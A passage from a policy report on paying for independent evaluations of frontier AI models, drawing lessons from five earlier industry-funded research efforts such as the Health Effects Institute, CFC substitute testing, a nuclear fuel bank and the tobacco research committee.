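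None of this would reveal an evaluation that a developer stopped halfway. Evaluators could fix that by publicly registering each evaluation before it starts, with the developer's name, the main questions and an expected completion date. If a report never appeared, readers could ask why. Some companies would refuse to take part if they couldn't withdraw without public notice, so registration might reduce the number of evaluations at first. METR could try registration in the similar exercise it tentatively plans for late 2026.

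A donor or a pool could pay for a second team to repeat a random sample of tests. If ten evaluations cost $2 million each, repeating two of them would cost about $4 million. The second team would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but not a public one. These checks would be particularly useful for Faculty's work, because Anthropic pays for it and has other business with Accenture.

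Evaluators could also disclose who funds them, any free computing they receive and their other business with developers. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September that set stricter minimum conditions. It said that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Accenture's work with Claude appears to break the condition on other commercial business. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a voluntary standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. This standard could give companies a common starting point for these terms.

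Evaluators would still worry about losing access after a harsh report. As with public bodies, a contract guaranteeing access for a fixed period would help, but only if the developer could not end it early at will. The contract should allow early termination only for a specific breach, such as a leak of confidential information, and an independent arbitrator should decide whether one had happened. Under a three-year contract, an evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year without losing access in the second, though it might become more cautious as renewal approached.

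## How other fields paid for safety work before governments acted

Since 1980 the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has used carmakers' money to study air pollution under rules that bar the carmakers from choosing its projects or editing its results. It is one of five earlier efforts to fund shared research or safety measures that have left a useful record. In the others, chemical companies tested substitutes for gases that destroy the ozone layer, technology companies paid for work on neglected internet software, a billionaire's gift helped start an international reserve of nuclear fuel, and cigarette makers funded research to delay action against smoking.

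### Research on car exhaust

In the 1970s the Clean Air Act allowed the US government to limit pollution from cars, but manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about the health science behind the limits. They set up the Health Effects Institute to produce research that everyone could accept, as its then president explained to Congress (Greenbaum 2012, *Testimony of Daniel S. Greenbaum*). The mandate therefore came before the research, which was meant to supply better evidence for applying and revising it.

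The EPA provides half of the institute's core budget, and 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines provide the other half. The agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If 28 companies matched that sum, each paid an average of $150,000 to $180,000 a year, less than a fifth of the annual pay Thomas assumes for one good AI engineer.

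The EPA and the industry must both approve the institute's board members, who can't be current employees of a sponsor. A committee of outside experts plans the research and awards grants by open competition. A second committee that had no part in the study reviews each report and publishes a commentary with it. The institute publishes all its results, including those that find no effect, and takes no position on policy. It doesn't reject scientists merely because they once took money from industry or the EPA, since Greenbaum thought that would exclude some of the best experts. The same problem could arise in AI, where evaluators are scarce.

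This independence had drawbacks. After six years, the institute had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million but had finished only four, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to its current decisions, so up to 56 percent may have been less useful to it. The auditors suggested that the agency and the institute discuss more openly which projects to pursue. They still judged the research to be high quality and found no reason to stop funding it.

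#### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known work began with a dispute over a Harvard study. Researchers had followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society when it set limits on fine particles in 1997.

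Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused to release the raw data. Protesters in Washington handed out fliers accusing the university of hiding "secret" data, according to *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard School of Public Health. Inside Climate News reported that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries led the effort to discredit the research.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to share their data with a team the institute would choose by competition (Health Effects Institute (2013)). Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the work from 1998 to 2000. His team found a programming error that had left out about 1 percent of the Harvard study's follow-up time. After correcting it, they reproduced nearly all the original numbers, including the 26 percent figure.

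The Health Effects Institute, which drew half its core budget from vehicle makers, had thus confirmed the evidence for limits that industry groups were fighting. The EPA had set those limits three years earlier, so the reanalysis helped to defend a mandate rather than prepare one. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists the EPA as a sponsor, alongside companies including BMW and Volvo. Taxpayers have paid part of the cost from the beginning, but never all of it.

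### Testing the substitutes for CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are barely toxic to people but destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to reduce CFC production. Chemists already had possible substitutes, but nobody knew whether it was safe to breathe them for years. Within months of the signing, the main CFC producers formed the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing to find out. Here too governments acted first, although the treaty did not pay for testing the substitutes.

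According to Derelanko's *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives*, the tests cost $3 million to $5 million per compound, and the companies had committed about $25 million by the time the programme covered five. Fifteen companies were then taking part, so each had committed about $1.7 million on average. If all fifteen had tested all five compounds separately, they would have spent about $375 million. Few would have tested all five, but the saving was still large.

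Producers also expected to save time by cooperating. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight producers expected to finish testing one substitute in five years instead of six or seven, while still competing to work out how to manufacture it. Only a limited number of laboratories could run long inhalation studies, and some compounds were so scarce that making enough for a test cost more than the test itself.

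The companies chose the work themselves. One committee controlled the money, and another, made up of toxicologists, selected the tests. Derelanko worked for a member company, so his favourable account of the programme calls for some caution. But the toxicologists used established international test guidelines where they could, which made it harder to design a test just so that a product would pass. They also reported at least one unwelcome result, that workers would need a stricter exposure limit for one substitute than for the CFC it replaced.

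Each manufacturing process leaves different impurities, so a company's list of impurities might reveal to rivals how it made its product. To protect these trade secrets, each company gave an independent accounting firm its list, with the highest level of each impurity. The firm combined the lists, and the toxicologists judged whether those levels were safe without learning which company had reported them.

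The programme eventually covered eight compounds and involved all 17 major producers. By late 1995 it was almost complete, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*. Another group of 12 producers promised $6 million over three years for outside research on the substitutes' environmental effects, and a similar amount for in-house research (The Scientist).

Governments mostly left this spending to industry. In 1990, when a member of the House of Lords asked what research was being done on the substitutes' long-term safety, the minister replied by describing the producers' programmes (Hansard). Public bodies did check some of the results. The US Navy and Air Force, for instance, asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review the evidence on two substitutes. Some of the substitutes strongly warm the climate, and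 in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

### Software after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic on many of the world's websites. On April 7, 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the software for two years. Large companies were free-riding on OpenSSL. They depended on it, but its developers had too little money and too few people to respond properly, according to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*.

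Seventeen days later the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Twelve companies backed it at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Intel and Microsoft (Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*). Five more backers joined the following month. The foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, told the technology news site eWeek that "sometimes it takes a crisis to do the right thing" (also quoted in Internet News' *Linux Foundation Comes to the #Heartbleed Rescue*, 2014).

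Backers had committed about $5.5 million over three years, according to eWeek (2015). That is an average of only about $110,000 a year from each of the 17 backers. It was still a large improvement for projects that had survived on very little. This suggests that some shared work stays unfunded because nobody has organised the payers rather than because it is expensive.

The Linux Foundation ran the fund with a steering group of backers, so the companies that paid also helped to choose the projects. Their influence mattered less than it would have in health research, because a company that relies on OpenSSL wants to find the flaws in it. An advisory board included the security expert Bruce Schneier and experienced open-source developers (Linux Foundation (2014)). The fund paid for developers to work full-time on important projects and for a security audit of OpenSSL.

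The initiative fixed some of the neglected software that people knew about, but it didn't find a permanent way to pay for the rest. No law required the companies to keep paying, and the initiative had no plan for a government to take over. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged it into the Open Source Security Foundation, which also relies mainly on company money. A year later researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a different program that volunteers maintained and companies everywhere used. Germany began funding open-source maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, eight years after Heartbleed.

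### A gift for a nuclear fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country that fears losing its supply has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce material for weapons. Governments had spent decades discussing an international reserve that would remove that reason, but they hadn't created one.

In March 2005 Sam Nunn, a former senator who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, called the investor Warren Buffett to ask for money (BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*). In September 2006 the nonprofit offered $50 million of Buffett's money to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, for a uranium reserve. In return, the IAEA had to approve the reserve and governments had to add $100 million in cash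 or uranium. Trend reported that both had to happen within two years.

They didn't. The European Union made its contribution in December 2008, after the deadline had passed, and Kuwait supplied the last of the required money in 2009. The Nuclear Threat Initiative kept its offer open. By then the contributions, in millions of dollars, were:

| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Warren Buffett, through the Nuclear Threat Initiative | 50 |
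| United States | 50 |
| European Union (€25 million) | About 32 |
| Kuwait | 10 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| Norway | 5 |
| Total | About 157 |

Governments had put up about $97 million, roughly $3 million short of the $100 million needed to release Buffett's $50 million. Kuwait's $10 million met that condition and released the full amount, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's announcement at the time, *Warren E. Buffett*.

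Winning approval took longer. Some members of the IAEA's board objected to the plan, and the nonprofit's staff spent months meeting delegations whose votes were uncertain, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The IAEA LEU Bank*. The American government also lobbied for the plan. The 35-member board approved the reserve in December 2010 (The Moscow Times' *UN to Start Uranium Bank* (2010)). Kazakhstan agreed to host it, and the first uranium arrived in 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

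It is hard to say how much the money improved safety. A reserve can work without lending anything if a country decides not to build an enrichment plant because the reserve exists, but nobody can count such decisions. Iran, which supporters had hoped to influence, continued to enrich uranium. The gift clearly succeeded, though, in turning private money into a public institution. Governments supplied two-thirds of the money, and an international agency controls the reserve.

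### Research that cigarette makers used for delay

By late 1953, at least five published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that they could create more doubt by funding science than by avoiding it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which hired an experienced scientist from the sugar industry, where a similar research foundation had started eleven years earlier.

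The companies eventually put well over $200 million into the committee's research grants. A board of outside scientists reviewed applications, which made it look independent. But company lawyers also selected "special projects" that might help the industry in court, so the scientists didn't control all the money.

The tobacco companies insisted that the evidence was incomplete, which is true of almost any scientific question. Scientists with no stake in cigarettes already considered it sufficient. In 1957 a study group that included members of two American government health institutes concluded that smoking was, beyond a reasonable doubt, a cause of lung cancer. Two years later a group of leading statisticians and epidemiologists accepted that there was more to learn but objected to waiting for the last piece of evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes both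 reviews.

The National Cancer Institute also invited tobacco company representatives to help plan its work on a less dangerous cigarette, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Officials thought the companies had expertise the government lacked and would have to make any new product themselves. Governments say much the same about AI developers today, with good reason, but the invitation gave the tobacco companies influence over a public programme as well as their own.

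A 1998 settlement with state governments dissolved the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had founded it to support a fraud in which they denied the harms of smoking and reassured the public (Kessler, 2006, in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). She found "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken racketeering laws, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Her ruling also barred the companies from recreating the council in another form. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the industry's misinformation had significantly delayed action on tobacco.

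### When a threat of regulation helps

The five efforts differed in the pressure on the payers, the terms of payment and the part that public bodies played:

| Effort | Legal pressure on the payers | Condition on the money | Who chose the work | Public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Law already in force | Equal shares from government and industry | Independent experts | Half the core funding from the start |
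| CFC substitutes | Treaty already signed | None | The companies | Review of some results |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Little | None | Backers, with expert advice | None planned |
| Nuclear fuel bank | None on the donor | $100 million from governments and IAEA approval | IAEA and its board | Full control |
| Tobacco committee | Rules the companies hoped to avoid | None | Outside scientists and company lawyers | Courts shut it down |

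Companies faced legal pressure in both the CFC programme and the tobacco committee, but the programme produced useful tests while the committee produced delay. Suppose a product earns its maker $100 million a year. Each year of slow research costs the company that amount if it can't sell the product until someone shows it is safe, but earns the company that amount if it can keep selling until someone proves the product is dangerous. The chemical companies were in the first position with their CFC substitutes, because they needed safety data before they could sell a new compound, and the tobacco companies were in the second.

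American AI developers are closer to the second position. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure, reports and, in one state, audits, but a missing or inconclusive test doesn't generally keep a model off the market. So a developer may gain from uncertainty even if it sincerely wants to resolve it. That incentive would be reversed by the later stage of Hassabis's plan, in which a model would have to pass tests before release, or by Amodei's proposal to let someone block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. If a government announced now that such a rule would take effect in two years, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for good tests in the meantime.

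The promise of a rule could also give developers a reason to pay for easy tests. The CFC producers were less able to do this because toxicologists already had standard methods for exposing animals to a gas and looking for tumours or birth defects. AI has few test methods that everyone accepts, so the promise of a rule would work better if someone other than the developers wrote the tests.

Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, several AI executives have warned the public about theirs. An AI company that wanted to delay a law would be more likely to say that the risks are serious but the science of testing is too young. The tobacco committee never told the public what evidence would be enough, but an AI developer could guard against this kind of delay by stating, before it funds a study, which result would make it change or withhold a model.

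### Matching conditions

Private gifts to American colleges appear to have replaced some state funding. Buffett's condition prevented this with the fuel bank, because the project wouldn't receive his $50 million if governments contributed too little. Like an assurance contract, the condition also protected each contributor from paying for a project that never reached its funding target.

The condition that governments add $100 million worked partly because the fuel bank was new. Governments had no existing budget for it that they could relabel as their share, so anyone could check whether they had added the money. A donor making a similar offer for AI safety research would need to require new money and explain how they would measure it.

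Suppose a foundation wanted to revive the Alignment Project, whose second round Britain had promised and then dropped. It could offer £9 million if governments committed £18 million of new money by a fixed date. The total would be £27 million, the same as the first round, with two-thirds of it public money. If governments could find only £12 million, the foundation would have to withdraw its offer or waive its condition.

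A proportional match, in which the foundation added 50 pence for every public pound, would avoid that choice but give the last contributor less incentive. Under such a match, Kuwait's $10 million would have drawn at most $5 million from Buffett instead of $50 million.

Deadlines create a similar problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative saved the fuel bank by keeping its offer open past the two-year deadline, but this also showed that the deadline wasn't firm. Governments may take their time if they expect a donor to extend its deadline. A donor funding AI tests that auditors need by January 2028 might do better to reduce its offer a little each month after the deadline than to cancel it or leave it unchanged.

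Matching conditions also give donors influence over taxpayers' money. The governments that paid $107 million for the fuel bank could have spent it on securing old warheads or inspecting nuclear sites, but Buffett's offer made the fuel bank more attractive. Reich's objection to the power of large foundations applies here. The requirement for IAEA approval partly answered it, since a board of 35 governments could refuse the gift and argued over the plan for years before accepting.

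The Health Effects Institute uses a less visible kind of matching. As GAO pointed out, the EPA gets $2 of research for each dollar it contributes. The carmakers do too. If both sides insist on equal shares, the institute loses $2 when a sponsor cuts its contribution by $1, which makes free-riding less attractive. It also means that a hostile administration could endanger the industry's half of the budget as well as the government's.

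### Keeping the payer away from the choice of work

Sponsored medical studies tend to favour the sponsor, and the Health Effects Institute was designed to prevent that bias. The Six Cities reanalysis suggests that the institute succeeded in at least one case where a sponsor's industry might have preferred a different answer. Neither the people who chose Krewski's team for the reanalysis nor the separate reviewers who checked its report worked for a carmaker.

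A board of scientists isn't enough by itself. The tobacco committee had one, but tobacco lawyers could still fund projects through the same organisation without the scientists' approval. At the Health Effects Institute, the Research Committee oversees all the research, the EPA shares control over who joins the board, and the institute publishes every result. For an AI fund, limits like these on sponsors would matter more than having a scientific board.

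Keeping funders out of project selection seems to matter less when they need the truth. The companies behind the Core Infrastructure Initiative helped choose its projects, but a hidden flaw in OpenSSL would have hurt them too. Similarly, AI developers would all like to know how hackers might steal their models, so they can probably choose those research projects without much harm. They have a weaker incentive to find out that a profitable model is too dangerous to release, so the Health Effects Institute's separation of funders from project selection is the better example for that research.

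### Planning for a public body to take over

Only the fuel bank began with a plan to put a public body in charge. Its donor knew which agency would run the reserve, and the agency had to agree before it received any money. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had no public body to take over its work, so after the first few years the work still depended on companies' willingness to pay.

A handover isn't always necessary. The CFC programme could stop in the 1990s because it had tested the compounds on its list, and their toxicity wouldn't change. An AI test is more like OpenSSL, which needs maintenance for as long as people use it. A donor funding a new test could therefore ask a public agency, before work begins, to adopt the test if it meets agreed standards. For example, the donor might cover the first three years, split the fourth year's cost with the agency and then stop funding it.

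The agency might refuse, particularly if it can't commit money that its legislature hasn't approved. A refusal would still be useful, because the donor would know from the start that it had to find another long-term payer or build a cheaper test. A donor can also hand over a test too early. An American donor that had transferred one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early 2026 might have seen it disappear from public view when the Center stopped publishing. The agreement should let the donor keep a copy of the test and the right to publish it.

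### How far these cases apply to AI

Five cases can show that an arrangement is possible but not how often it works. They are well known partly because they were unusually successful or, in tobacco's case, unusually harmful, while many small funds that failed have left little trace. The helpful features also tended to occur together. The Health Effects Institute had public money, equal shares and independent experts, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most. Much of the evidence on these cases comes from interested parties, including the institute's own president, a toxicologist at a chemical company and the nonprofit that proposed the fuel bank. GAO's review and the tobacco ruling are more independent.

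AI also changes much faster than these fields did. The CFC producers needed about eight years to test eight compounds, and the Health Effects Institute finished four projects in its first six years. Developers may replace a model several times in that period, and some tests would become too easy before anyone published the results. Companies organised the Core Infrastructure Initiative in less than three weeks, but only after the damage had been done. It would make sense to set up an AI fund, its board and its contracts before a new danger appears, so that the money is ready.

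Secrecy is also a greater obstacle in AI. Scientists can measure a city's air without a carmaker's permission, but an evaluator can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates. The Six Cities reanalysis offers a partial solution. Harvard let an outside team check its participants' records while keeping them private, and a developer could do the same with its records of failed safeguards, provided that someone else chose the team.

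Having only a few frontier developers makes a fund easier to organise but harder to keep stable. If 28 companies pay equal shares of half a budget, the departure of one removes less than 2 percent of the total. If six companies pay that half, one departure removes more than 8 percent, so a threat to leave has more influence on the people who run the fund.

Small numbers also make it harder to share secrets anonymously. Suppose the three founders of the planned Standards Authority copied the CFC producers and gave an accounting firm their lists of safety failures to combine. Each company would recognize its own failures, leaving only two possible sources for the others, and a distinctive failure might reveal which company it came from. The CFC producers were harder to identify because each had up to 16 rivals. The AI companies could make identification harder by including Meta, xAI and smaller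 developers, and by asking the firm to describe failures in general terms, though general descriptions may also leave out details that others need to fix the problem.
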